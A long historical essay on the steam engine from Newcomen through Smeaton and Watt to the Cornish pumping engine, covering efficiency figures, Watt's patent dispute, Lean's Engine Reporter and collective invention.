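Ferguson objects that this is hindsight. Newcomen had many known parts to choose from, and he left out some of the most familiar, such as the crank and flywheel. He changed most of the parts he did use so much that Ferguson thinks the line between adapting and inventing becomes artificial. He could also have put the parts together differently, for example by laying the cylinder on its side or pushing the piston with steam at 8 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. On a 21-inch piston, that pressure would have given about 2,800 pounds of force, slightly more than the vacuum gave.

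Dickinson's description fits the boiler and roughly fits the cylinder and beam, but it does not fit the valve gear or the injected water. Without these, the engine would have been slow and needed constant attention. Papin's gunpowder cylinder had already produced 6 or 7 pounds per square inch, about as much as Newcomen's engine did. Newcomen added a way to repeat the stroke a dozen times a minute, all day. In the stages of invention described earlier, Papin had the idea and a working device, and Newcomen made the first useful one.

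### Smeaton's experiments

The engine spread quickly. *The Newcomen Engine* counts about 110 built by 1733, at around £1,200 each. The engines also grew larger, helped by iron cylinders, which were cheaper to make in large sizes than brass ones. Ferguson says the largest engines had cylinders seven feet across and produced well over 100 horsepower.

Newcomen's engine was inefficient. Pole writes that a large one in Cornwall burned £3,000 worth of coal a year, and that for half a century engineers trying to reduce this concentrated on the boiler. They carried the flames around it in a spiral or through it in tubes, and some built boilers of granite. Pole says these attempts all failed, and that the engine of 1720 was nearly as good as any before Smeaton's. Nuvolari gives more credit than Pole does to gradual improvements in how manufacturers made the parts.

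John Smeaton, who had described de Moura's version of Savery's pump, built a Newcomen engine for a London water company in 1767, but it disappointed him and he set out to learn what made an engine good. In 1769 he calculated the performance of 15 engines around Newcastle. Pole converted his results into duty, which averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million, a factor of 2.3 between engines of the same basic design. One 60-inch engine was more powerful than a 75-inch one. *The Newcomen Engine* lists some of the causes Smeaton found, including loose or tight pistons, short strokes, badly placed grates and too much water on top of the piston.

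Smeaton then built a small experimental engine at his home near Leeds. According to Masterton's *Smeaton vs Watt* (2024), Smeaton made 130 tests between 1770 and 1772, changing one factor at a time. He varied the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the cold-water nozzle and the type of coal. He also tried insulating the piston and warming the boiler's water supply with the hot water drained from the cylinder.

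Smeaton needed experiments to choose the best load for the piston. In a 1779 report on a Scottish colliery engine, printed in his collected *Reports*, he explains that an engine carrying 5 pounds per square inch does as much work as one carrying 10 if it moves twice as fast. A heavy load slows the engine and a light one wastes part of each stroke, so the best load lies between the two. Builders had used anything from under 5 pounds to more than 10. Smeaton says that the original patentees chose a little over 8, which is lower than Rolt and Allen's figure, and that the best engineers of his time had settled on about 7. After what he calls "very laborious experiments", he chose slightly under 8, a figure that includes the work of raising the cold water for the jet.

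Smeaton applied this to the Scottish engine. Its 62-inch piston made a little over 11 six-foot strokes a minute, so it travelled about 67 feet a minute under load. He calculated that with the right proportions it would make slightly fewer strokes, each more than eight feet long, and travel about 83 feet a minute. The same cylinder could then do about a quarter more work.

He built his first full-size engine on these principles for Long Benton colliery, near Newcastle. He received the commission in 1772, which histories often give as the engine's date, but according to Grace's Guide's *John Smeaton* it started in February 1774. Smeaton dates the use of his improvements to the beginning of that year. Pole gives the engine's duty as 9.45 million, or about 1 per cent of the heat in the coal. Nuvolari says this almost doubled earlier results, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which earlier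 engine it is compared with.

| Earlier engine | Duty (millions) | Gain at Long Benton |
|---|---|---|
| The engine it replaced | 4.6 | About 100% |
| Average of Smeaton's 15 engines, 1769 | 5.59 | 69% |
| Best of the 15 | 7.44 | 27% |

Grace's Guide gives the new engine a slightly lower duty, 9.1 million, which is still about twice that of the old one. The Science Museum Group's *Atmospheric Engine by John Smeaton, 1772* calls it 25 per cent more efficient than any earlier engine. That 25 per cent is the fairest measure of what Smeaton added to the best existing practice. Bringing the average engine up to the level of the best existing one would have raised its duty by even more, 33 per cent, from 5.59 to 7.44 million.

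Smeaton added some parts, such as a wooden layer under the piston to keep in heat and a device that used trickling water to set the pace of the strokes. He also designed a mill for boring cylinders more accurately. But Pole found no important invention among his changes, and thought that better proportions alone had raised the duty by nearly 50 per cent. Masterton says that Smeaton patented none of his changes.

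In 1775 Smeaton built an engine with a 72-inch cylinder for the Chacewater mine in Cornwall, then the most powerful in existence. By his own report, its duty exceeded that of the two engines it replaced by a ratio of 7 to 4. It still wasted coal by condensing the steam inside the cylinder. Smeaton knew that better proportions could improve an engine only up to a maximum that, as he wrote in 1779, "without new principles of power cannot be exceeded".

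## Watt's separate condenser and the patent that protected it

In the winter of 1763–4 James Watt, who made and repaired scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, was working on the university's model of a Newcomen engine. The model used far more steam than he expected, and his search for the reason led him to the separate condenser in 1765. Watt then needed ten years, two backers and a new way of boring cylinders to produce an engine that customers would buy. Parliament extended his patent to 1800, and economists still argue about whether the patent helped or hindered the steam engine's development.

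### Measuring the waste

The best account of the experiments is Watt's own, which James Muirhead reprinted in *The Life of James Watt*. The model's cylinder was two inches across, with a six-inch stroke. After Watt repaired the model, it made only a few strokes at a time because the boiler couldn't supply steam fast enough.

Watt first blamed the model's size. Steam condenses on cold metal, and a small cylinder has more metal surface for each cubic inch of steam. A cylinder two inches across has two square inches of side wall for every cubic inch inside, 30 times as much as one 60 inches across. The model's brass also conducted heat better than the cast iron of large engines. So Watt built a bigger model with a six-inch cylinder made of wood, which he soaked in linseed oil and baked dry. It still condensed proportionally more steam than Desaguliers had reported for full-size engines, and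 the wood would not last.

Watt then measured how much water expands when it boils. He boiled away the water in a flask until only steam filled it, let the steam condense, and weighed the result. He concluded that water expands about 1,800 times, a little more than the modern figure. He also built a boiler that showed how much water had evaporated, and used it to work out that each stroke of the engine took several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, puts the loss at nearly four-fifths, which means that the engine used about five cylinderfuls of steam for each stroke and about four of them condensed before they could do anything.

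A rough calculation makes this believable. The steam that fills a cylinder two inches in diameter and six inches long weighs about 0.19 grams and gives off about 420 joules of heat when it condenses. If the brass was a tenth of an inch thick, the side wall weighed about 525 grams, and 420 joules would warm it by about 2 °C. So if the cold water cooled the wall by an average of 8 °C at each stroke, four cylinderfuls of steam would have to condense to reheat it.

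Using less cold water would only have weakened the vacuum. The chemist William Cullen and others had recently found that water in a vacuum boils at less than 100 °F (38 °C), so Watt had to cool the cylinder below that temperature to get a good vacuum but keep it at 212 °F to avoid wasting steam. He decided that the older engineers had been wise to settle for a poor vacuum and a load of six or seven pounds per square inch.

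### What Black's theory contributed

Watt was also puzzled by how hot the cooling water became. To investigate, he ran steam from a tea-kettle through a glass tube into cold water until the water was nearly boiling. The water's weight had increased by about a sixth, so one pound of steam could bring about six pounds of cold water to the boil.

He took this result to Joseph Black, a chemist at the university, who explained his theory of latent heat. Boiling water absorbs a large amount of heat without getting hotter, and steam releases this heat when it condenses. Watt's figure was accurate. A kilogram of steam releases about 2,260 kilojoules as it condenses, about six times the 377 or so needed to heat a kilogram of water from 10 °C to 100 °C.

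Many later writers treated the condenser as an application of Black's theory. The University of Houston traces this view to John Robison, a student of Black's and friend of Watt's, who published Black's lectures after Black's death with a dedication saying that Watt owed his invention to Black's instruction. Watt denied this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, a letter printed in 1820, shortly after his death. He wrote that he had been too busy to attend Black's lectures or anyone else's. Latent heat was useful for calculating how much cold water an engine needed, he wrote, but it "did not lead to the improvements". Those depended on two simpler facts, that steam condenses when it touches something cold and that water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum.

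Watt had an interest in defending his originality, but he was probably right, because someone could design a condenser knowing only that a cold cylinder wastes steam, without knowing why steam carries so much heat. The theory did explain why the wasted steam took so much fuel to make, and Smiles thinks it made Watt more determined to prevent the waste. Black also helped Watt set up the flask experiment. In his lectures, Black took some credit for suggesting the improvement, but in a testimonial for a patent trial in 1796–7, which Watt quotes, he called Watt its "sole inventor".

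### The second vessel

Watt said the idea came to him on a Sunday walk across Glasgow Green. The story may be true, but he told it to a Glasgow tradesman in 1817, more than 50 years after the walk. Robison's recollection gives a rough date for the idea. When Robison left town in about May 1765, Watt had not found a way to keep the cylinder hot, but a fortnight later Watt had found and tested one.

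Steam expands into any empty space it can reach. If a valve connects the cylinder to a second vessel that contains no air, steam rushes across. If cold water cools the second vessel without touching the cylinder, the steam condenses there and more steam follows, until both vessels are nearly empty.

This created some new problems, which Watt says he solved in his head within a day or two.

| Problem | Watt's solution |
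|---|---|
| Water and air collect in the condenser | Pump them out |
| The water that sealed Newcomen's piston would boil in a hot cylinder | Seal the piston with wax, tallow or other grease |
| Air entering the open top would cool the cylinder | Close the top and push the piston with steam |
| The piston rod has to pass through the closed top | Fit a packed, airtight collar around the rod |
| The cylinder loses heat through its wall | Surround it with a jacket of steam, then one of wood |

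In the pumping engine that resulted, as Michigan State University explains, there is always steam above the piston, at about atmospheric pressure. One stroke goes like this:

1. The piston is at the top, with steam above and below it. A valve opens between the bottom of the cylinder and the condenser.
2. The steam below the piston flows into the condenser and turns to water, leaving a partial vacuum.
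3. The steam above pushes the piston down, and the other end of the beam lifts the pump rods.
4. The valve to the condenser closes, and steam enters below the piston. The pressure is now equal on both sides, so the weight of the pump rods pulls the piston up again.

Strictly speaking, this is no longer an atmospheric engine, because steam pushes the piston instead of air. The force is about the same.

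Watt tested the idea with a large brass syringe as the cylinder and some thin tin pipes, standing in cold water, as the condenser. The model lifted about 18 pounds. According to Smiles, when Robison next visited, Watt told him, "I have now made an engine that shall not waste a particle of steam". He later replaced the pipes with an empty vessel and a jet of cold water, because the pipes needed to condense the steam in a large engine would have taken up a lot of room, and dirty water would have coated them with a crust that kept the heat in.

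### Backers and cylinders

Watt could afford to experiment with a syringe on a workbench, but not to build a full-size engine. His first backer was John Roebuck, an industrialist who needed to drain his coal mines and took two-thirds of the patent in return for his support. Watt received the patent in January 1769 for a method of "lessening the consumption of steam, and, consequently, of fuel". The engine he built near Roebuck's house worked badly, and its cylinder was one of the main reasons.

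Roebuck ran out of money in 1772. He owed £1,200 to Matthew Boulton, who owned a large metalworking factory near Birmingham, and Boulton accepted Roebuck's share of the patent as payment. According to The Peerage, Watt moved to Birmingham in 1774 and became Boulton's partner in 1775. Boulton brought capital, skilled metalworkers and contacts in Parliament. The patent was due to expire in 1783, which left little time to recover the cost of development, so the partners asked Parliament to extend it. An Act of 1775 extended it to 1800. Johnson's *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* disputes historians' frequent claim that the statesman Edmund Burke opposed the extension as an unnecessary monopoly.

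Watt's separate condenser required a more accurately bored cylinder. Newcomen could use a roughly finished one because the water on top of the piston filled the gaps. Watt couldn't use water, and grease only works if the gap is narrow all the way round. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate machine for boring cannon, and he soon built one for cylinders. In older machines, the cutter sat on the end of a long bar and tended to follow any unevenness in the casting. Wilkinson passed the bar right through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, so the cutter had to travel in a straight line. Boulton reported in 1776 that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling.

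Ferguson dates Watt's first successful full-size engine to 1775, ten years after the syringe experiment. Watt was waiting for money and for a machine that Wilkinson had developed to make guns, so better ideas about steam would not have sped him up much.

### Duty and the royalty

Nuvolari gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for Newcomen engines with Smeaton's improvements, 18 million for Watt's first pumping engines and 26 million for his later ones. Assuming an 84-pound bushel of coal, the efficiency of the best engines rose from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent and then to nearly 3. Watt's first engines therefore needed a little over half as much coal as the best Newcomen engine for the same work, and his later ones less than 40 per cent as much.

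This is a large gain, but much smaller than expected from the model. If full-size engines had also wasted four-fifths of their steam, eliminating the waste would have multiplied their duty by five. Most of the difference probably comes from cylinder size, as Watt had suspected at the start.

Ordinary engines also fell short of the best ones. In 1798, Boulton and Watt's patent suit led two Cornishmen to measure every engine in the county. According to Grace's Guide, the average duty was about 17 million, slightly less than Watt's pumping engines had achieved at first.

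Boulton and Watt made most of their money from royalties. They supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts at cost, and the mine bought the rest and put up the building. Each year, the mine then paid them a third of the value of the coal that the engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. If a Watt engine replaced the large Newcomen engine that burned £3,000 worth of coal a year in Cornwall and halved its consumption, it would save £1,500 a year. The mine would pay £500 of that in royalties, a sixth of its old coal bill, and keep £1,000.

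| Newcomen duty (millions) | Watt duty (millions) | Coal saved | Royalty, as share of old coal bill | Saving kept by the mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 18 | 44% | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 26 | 62% | 21% | 41% |
| 7 | 26 | 73% | 24% | 49% |

On these terms, switching could not raise a mine's running costs. The offer was most attractive where coal was expensive, as in Cornwall, which got its coal by sea from Wales. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801, and in the first few years Cornwall provided more than 40 per cent of their business. A coal mine had much less to gain, because its fuel was cheap.

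The weak point in the calculation was that the Newcomen engine usually didn't exist, so someone had to estimate how much coal it would have burned. For a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million, the royalty is almost three-quarters higher if the Newcomen engine is assumed to have a duty of 7 million than if it matches Smeaton's 9.45 million. Nuvolari also lists complaints that the royalty was highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mine produced least, and that the owners learned what they owed only after the payment was due. By the 1790s, according to Technics History's *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022), people in Cornwall saw Boulton and Watt as grasping monopolists.

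### From pumping to factory work

A pump needs only a strong pull and still works if the engine pauses between strokes, but a spinning machine or a grindstone needs a shaft that turns continuously at a steady speed. Before the 1780s, a factory owner who wanted steam power usually had to use an engine to pump water onto a waterwheel. Watt made several changes that let the engine turn a shaft directly.

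A crank is the easiest way to turn a shaft with a rod that goes back and forth, with a heavy flywheel to carry it past the dead points. Cranks were ancient, but James Pickard had patented their use in a steam engine. Watt thought rivals had unfairly beaten him to it, though nobody seems to have produced much evidence of this. According to Electric Scotland, Watt patented other methods of producing rotation in October 1781, including the "sun-and-planet" gear. This has one toothed wheel fixed to the connecting rod and another on the shaft of the flywheel. As the beam rocks, the first wheel travels around the second and turns it. The gear makes the flywheel turn twice for each cycle of the engine, but it is more complicated than a crank. Boulton and Watt switched to the crank in 1794, when Pickard's patent expired.

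In the pumping engine, the piston did work only on the way down. In 1782 Watt made the engine double-acting by letting steam into the top and bottom of the cylinder alternately and connecting the opposite end to the condenser each time, so that the piston pushed on the way up as well as pulling on the way down. The same cylinder could then do about twice as much work and drive the flywheel more evenly.

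But a chain cannot push, so Watt could no longer use Newcomen's arch heads and needed a rigid connection that would still keep the piston rod moving straight. In 1783 or 1784 he devised a linkage called the parallel motion. In its simplest form, two bars swing from fixed pivots on opposite sides, and a short link joins their free ends. As the bars move up and down, the top of the link shifts slightly to one side and the bottom to the other, so the middle, where the piston rod can be attached, travels in very nearly a straight line. Watt then added a parallelogram of rods to make the arrangement more compact. Ferguson counts the parallel motion and the condenser as Watt's two most original inventions.

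In 1788 Watt added a governor, which kept the engine's speed steady. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, for example because a worker disconnects a machine, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Watt took the device from grain mills, where it adjusted the gap between the millstones. Ferguson thinks Watt's use of it introduced the world to feedback, in which a machine corrects itself according to its own performance.

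With this combination, an engine that Boulton and Watt installed in their own factory in 1788 drove 43 metalworking machines from a cylinder less than 19 inches across, according to *Wonders of World Engineering*. *Industrial Revolution* says that Boulton and Watt had over 500 engines at work by 1800, most of them with the sun-and-planet gear. But by an estimate Ferguson quotes, they built only about a third of the steam engines made during the patent years. At least one other builder had made a two-cylinder Newcomen engine that could turn machinery.

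### Did the patent hold back progress?

The economists Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent may have set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. As evidence, they report that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while his patents were in force, and more than 4,000 a year in the 30 years afterwards. They also say that fuel efficiency hardly changed during the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

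The horsepower figures are much less striking as growth rates. Boldrin and Levine use figures of 5,000 horsepower for 1760 and 35,000 for 1800. Their figure of 100,000 for 1815 is the average of estimates for 1800 and 1830, which implies about 165,000 in 1830.

| Period | Horsepower at start | Horsepower at end | Added per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 750 | 5.0% |
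| 1800–1830 | 35,000 | about 165,000 | about 4,300 | 5.3% |

Steam power grew at nearly the same percentage rate in both periods. Perhaps it would have grown faster without the patent, but the jump from 750 to 4,000 is not evidence of that, because any quantity that grows by 5 per cent a year adds a larger amount each year. The claim about efficiency is also weak, because it leaves out the gain from Watt's own engine and because the rise that Boldrin and Levine describe began about ten years after the patent expired.

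Their better example is Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer who patented a compound engine in 1781. In a compound engine, steam pushes a piston in one cylinder, then expands into a second, larger cylinder and pushes another, which gets more work out of the same steam. Hornblower's engine also used a separate condenser, so he needed Watt's permission to sell it. Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to rival engineers, according to Nuvolari, and some Cornish mines responded by putting up "pirate" engines. In 1799 the courts upheld Watt's patent, and Hornblower had to pay a large sum in past royalties. Another engineer, Arthur Woolf, revived the compound engine in 1804.

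This is a clear case of a blocking patent, but it is hard to say how much progress the patent blocked. Boldrin and Levine call Hornblower's engine significantly more efficient than Watt's. But Hornblower used low-pressure steam, so his second cylinder may have gained little more than it lost in extra friction and cooling. Woolf's engines used steam at higher pressure, which can expand much further before it is too weak to be useful.

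High-pressure steam is the most important part of the dispute. Steam at high enough pressure can push a piston without a vacuum and then be released into the air. An engine that works this way needs no condenser, so it can be small and light enough to drive a locomotive. Boldrin and Levine say that Watt's patent covered this kind of engine too, and that Boulton and Watt used the patent to stop their employee William Murdoch from developing a steam carriage in the 1780s. Watt did include such an engine in his 1769 specification. Murdoch's case is poor evidence that the patent blocked development, though, because his employers could have discouraged him without it.

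Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but they blame factors other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. According to the summary in Langlois (2010), *Intellectual Steam*, they also argue that British law did not allow anyone to patent a general idea, so Watt's protection covered only the condenser as a specific device. Boilermakers' metal was also not yet good enough for high pressures.

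Watt's early experiments support them. In 1761 or 1762, before he worked on the Newcomen model, Watt used steam from a pressure vessel to lift 15 pounds with a piston a third of an inch across. That takes about 170 pounds per square inch, or nearly 12 times atmospheric pressure. He saw that he could turn this into an engine, but gave up the idea partly because the boiler might burst and the joints would be hard to seal. He had no patent to protect at the time, although he wrote this account much later. Engine use after 1800 also fits. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, note that Lancashire continued to prefer Watt's low-pressure engine when anyone was free to build the alternative.

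Selgin and Turner even suggest that the patent may have hastened high-pressure engines by giving Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who developed them, a reason to design an engine that did not infringe it. This is possible, but it means partly conceding Boldrin and Levine's point, because Trevithick had a reason to avoid the condenser only if Watt's patent kept other engineers from using it.

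Scholars also disagree about how strictly Boulton and Watt enforced the patent. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) uses new archival material to show that the partners were reluctant to sue and "ultimately willing to license" their technology. This contradicts Nuvolari and the economist Frederic Scherer, a supporter of patents whom Boldrin and Levine quote. Scherer concluded that the refusal to license clearly slowed the development of improvements. The two sides may be describing different years or different customers. A licence to run a Watt engine is of little use to an engineer who wants to sell a better one, and a licence offered in the late 1790s would have come too late for Hornblower, who had patented his engine in 1781.

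Bottomley also considers the condenser an almost ideal example of how patents encourage development. Watt had invented and tested it three years before he applied for the patent, so the patent didn't cause the invention. But Roebuck and Boulton each took a share of the patent in return for money, and without it they would have had much less reason to pay for years of unsuccessful engines. This argument justifies the original patent better than it justifies the extension. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the business had broken even by 1783, the year the original patent would have expired. But Boulton could not have known this in 1775, and an investor who had just seen Roebuck go bankrupt would want a chance of making a profit.

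Even if the patent slowed engineering, it is unlikely to have delayed the Industrial Revolution by decades. Langlois cites the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never invented his engine. If the whole engine added so little, blocking improvements to it cannot have cost the economy much before 1800. Von Tunzelmann's figure doesn't cover the following decades, when railways came to depend on high-pressure steam and a delay to it could have cost far more.

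## The Cornish pumping engine and its published results

By the early 1840s the best pumping engines in Cornwall had a duty of more than 100 million, nearly four times that of Watt's later engines. Cornish engineers took out few patents while making these improvements, and many of the mines published their engines' results every month.

### Expensive coal and a slack decade

Cornwall had deep, wet copper and tin mines but no coal, so ships had to bring it from South Wales. In *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, Nuvolari (2004) finds that between 1800 and 1850 coal cost more in Cornwall than in Manchester, Leeds or Birmingham, though less than in London. In 1811 one mine, Dolcoath, spent £11,180 on coal. Doubling the duty of its engines (the work they did per bushel of coal) would have saved it thousands of pounds a year.

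When Watt's patent expired in 1800, the mine owners stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt and no longer had to pay royalties. For about ten years they were content with this saving and did not try to improve their engines. Nuvolari writes that they even neglected maintenance. In 1811 Dolcoath's three pumping engines had duties of 13, 8 and 8 million, compared with a county average of about 17 million in 1798. John Lean, who later inspected the engines, blamed careless engineers and enginemen, and wrote that part of the mine flooded every winter.

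### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers, known as captains, appointed Joel Lean to measure their engines and publish the results each month. They wanted to find out which designs worked best and to make the engineers compete. A local newspaper printed the first three reports. From 1812 they came out separately as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which lasted until 1904. Lean's family ran it for most of that time. Mines could choose whether to have their engines reported, and those that did paid the reporter a small fee.

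The *Reporter* listed each engine's cylinder diameter, load, stroke length, pumps, coal consumption, number of strokes, duty and engineer in charge. The Leans calculated the duty from a month's work. If the pumps held 60,000 pounds of water and raised it 8 feet at each of 250,000 strokes, while the boilers burned 2,400 bushels of coal, the duty would be 60,000 × 8 × 250,000 ÷ 2,400, or 50 million foot-pounds per bushel.

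The Leans secured the stroke counter with a Bramah lock, a type that nobody picked until 1851, although its maker offered 200 guineas to anyone who could. The other measurements were easier to get wrong. The Leans calculated the weight of the water from the size of the pumps, so they overstated it when a pump leaked or drew in air. Three tests in the 1830s found overstatements of about 4, 8 and 13.5 per cent. An engineer could also cheat by making the engine take shorter strokes than the *Reporter* assumed.

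Some large mines therefore checked the duty daily with a second counter. Some also paid their engineers a bonus, called "million-money", when an engine exceeded its expected duty.

The tables left out the steam pressure in the boiler and the point in the stroke at which the engine stopped admitting steam, both of which were important. Nuvolari, in *Collective Inventions*, thinks engineers shared much of this knowledge through letters, conversations and visits to each other's engines. They learned from the *Reporter* which engines were worth visiting.

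### Trevithick's engine of 1812

Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812. It had a single cylinder and kept Watt's condenser, but it used steam at a much higher pressure and admitted it for only part of the stroke. Other engineers soon adopted this basic design.

The engine went through the same cycle as Watt's pumping engine, except that the steam valve closed early in the stroke, at a point called the cut-off. The trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way down, which made the beam lift the heavy pump rods. As the rods sank under their own weight, they drove plungers that forced the water up.

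In expansive working, the engine cuts off the steam supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way. The boiler therefore supplies much less steam for each stroke, which saves fuel. Without the early cut-off, the cylinder is full of high-pressure steam when the piston reaches the bottom, and that steam goes to the condenser when it could still have done a lot of work.

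We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the steam's pressure halves whenever its volume doubles, and that the condenser leaves 2 pounds per square inch pushing back against the piston. Pressures here are relative to a perfect vacuum, so 15 pounds per square inch is roughly atmospheric pressure and 55 is about 40 pounds above it.

| Steam pressure (lb per sq. in.) | Steam admitted for | Condenser | Average net pressure on piston | Work per pound of steam (first row = 1) |
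|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Whole stroke | Yes | 13 | 1.0 |
| 15 | First quarter | Yes | 7 | 2.1 |
| 55 | Whole stroke | Yes | 53 | 1.1 |
| 55 | First quarter | No | 18 | 1.5 |
| 55 | First quarter | Yes | 31 | 2.6 |

High pressure alone saves very little fuel. Most of the saving comes from expansion, which Watt had tried and which in theory also works with low-pressure steam. But low-pressure steam soon has little force left as it expands. Friction equal to 3 pounds per square inch would use over 40 per cent of the net pressure in the second row of the table, but only 10 per cent in the last. The engine in the second row would also need a cylinder more than four times as large to do the same work per stroke. High pressure made expansion practical and required little extra fuel, because making a pound of steam at 55 pounds per square inch takes only 2 or 3 per cent more heat than making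 a pound at 15.

Expansion suited pumping well. The strong push at the start of the stroke set the heavy rods moving, and their momentum helped carry them on as the steam pressure fell. Mill engines had to run more steadily, so they could not use expansion as much.

Existing engines could also be improved. According to Grace's Guide, Trevithick converted a Watt engine at the Wheal Chance mine to expansive working by adding high-pressure boilers and a second engine of his own design.

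Trevithick didn't patent the Wheal Prosper engine and seems to have regarded it as a small demonstration that anyone could copy. He took out five patents on other steam inventions, so he wasn't opposed to patents in general. He was in South America from 1816 to 1827 and could not have controlled how people used his design from there.

Arthur Woolf, who had revived the compound engine, returned to Cornwall in 1812 and offered his patented engine for a share of the fuel savings, much as Boulton and Watt had done. Most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818. In 1825 the mining entrepreneur John Taylor ordered one compound engine and one single-cylinder engine for the same mine to find out which was better. They achieved the same duty, and from then on engineers generally chose the single-cylinder engine because it was cheaper to build.

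### The danger of high-pressure boilers

Watt had feared that a high-pressure boiler would burst. In 1817 one exploded on a steamboat at Norwich, killing eleven people, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The House of Commons set up a committee to find out how to prevent such explosions, and Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* prints a summary of the evidence.

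The boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder with one end replaced in cast iron, and its safety valve had too much weight on it. Much of the inquiry concerned which metal was safer. Wrought iron usually tore open and let the steam and water escape, whereas cast iron could burst like a shell. But a foundry could cast a boiler two inches thick, while a wrought-iron one depended on rivets to hold its plates together.

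A boiler's shape also affected how much pressure it could hold. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler equals the steam pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the metal. At a steam pressure of 40 pounds per square inch, the stress in the wall of a boiler four feet across with half-inch walls is 40 × 24 ÷ 0.5, or 1,920 pounds per square inch. Halving the diameter halves the stress. Trevithick made his boilers long and narrow, and Woolf built his from several small cast-iron tubes.

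Thomas Lean, who then ran the *Reporter* with his brother John, told the committee that high-pressure engines were not dangerous at all. The Cornish boilers worked at about 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere, and their makers had tested them to 300. He said he was willing to sit on a cast-iron boiler while it exploded, because it would give way underneath. The engineer Andrew Vivian pointed out that a low-pressure boiler at the Wheal Abraham mine had exploded in 1811, scalding six men, three of whom died. Both men had an interest in the outcome, since the mines employed Lean, and three of the largest had sent Vivian to ask Parliament not to restrict high-pressure engines.

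Lean also said that these engines had saved at least two-fifths of the coal used in the county. John Taylor put the average duty at about 20 million and that of the best high-pressure engines at 43 to 45 million. If 20 million was the average for all engines, Lean's figure implies that the average had previously been 12 million or less. That is believable for the neglected engines of 1811 but too low for those of 1798, so part of the saving came from restoring duty that had been lost between those years.

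The committee proposed that passenger steamboats should have wrought-iron or copper boilers with two safety valves, one out of the engineman's reach, and that an engineer should inspect the boilers. The valves would have to open at no more than a third of the pressure at which the engineer had tested the boiler. The committee did not recommend banning high pressure.

Cornwall had no boiler explosions between 1831 and 1850, when its engines were at their best, according to figures that Nuvolari reproduces. So people with long experience of high pressure, at least, could use it safely.

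### Improvements without inventors

Pole recorded that between 1821 and the early 1840s, the average duty of the reported engines rose from 28 million to above 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million. With a bushel taken as 94 pounds, the best engines turned nearly 10 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work.

Pole attributed the gains to higher pressure, earlier cut-off, larger boiler surfaces, better pumps and great care to prevent heat loss. The changes had been so gradual that he found it hard to say "precisely when, how or by whom" they had been made. People simply called the result the Cornish engine.

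A few of the steps can be credited to particular engineers. In 1826 Samuel Grose introduced a system of lagging, or insulation. His engines soon passed 60 million and then 80 million. By October 1827 his main rival, Woolf, had used the same system in an engine that also passed 60 million. Grose had not patented the system, although the scientist Davies Gilbert had advised him to. Woolf did not patent the improved steam valve he invented in 1823 either.

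### Collective invention

The economist Robert Allen introduced the term collective invention in 1983 for cases in which rival firms openly share their designs and results and improve on them in small steps. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm built a new blast furnace, it told its competitors about the furnace's design and performance. They learned more from engineering meetings, journals and visits. The next firm to build a furnace could then take the changes that had worked slightly further.

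As Nuvolari recounts, Cleveland's furnaces grew in this way from 50 to 80 feet high, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600 to 1,400 °F. Both changes saved fuel. Cleveland's share of British iron production rose from 9 per cent in 1854 to 30 per cent in 1873.

Nuvolari argues that Cornwall was another case, and gives three reasons why sharing took hold there.

No theory could predict how well a new engine would perform. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated, although some engines had already passed 80 million. Engineers had to learn from existing engines instead, and they learned more when they had more engines to compare. The Leans' tables showed, for instance, that duty increased with cylinder diameter up to about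 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later, the engineer James Sims recommended a cylinder of 85 inches, and advised anyone who needed more power to build two engines.

The mines' owners also had less reason than most competitors to keep secrets. Investors usually divided a Cornish mine into 64 shares, and many held shares in several mines. An investor with shares in two mines gained when one copied a better engine from the other.

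Mines hired engineers one engine at a time to design it and supervise its construction, while separate firms made the parts, so a high duty in the *Reporter* advertised the engineer. Publishing the results served both the investors, who wanted every engine to improve, and the engineers, who each wanted to be ahead of the others.

Cornwall's experience with Boulton and Watt had also left many people there hostile to patents. In his 2001 paper, Nuvolari counts 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852. Cornish engineers took out 14 of them, or 1.6 per cent, which is very few for a county that led the world in the efficiency of its pumping engines. In Nuvolari's later and larger count, in *Data for engineering design*, Cornwall's share falls from 9.4 per cent up to 1812 to 0.9 per cent from 1813 to 1852.

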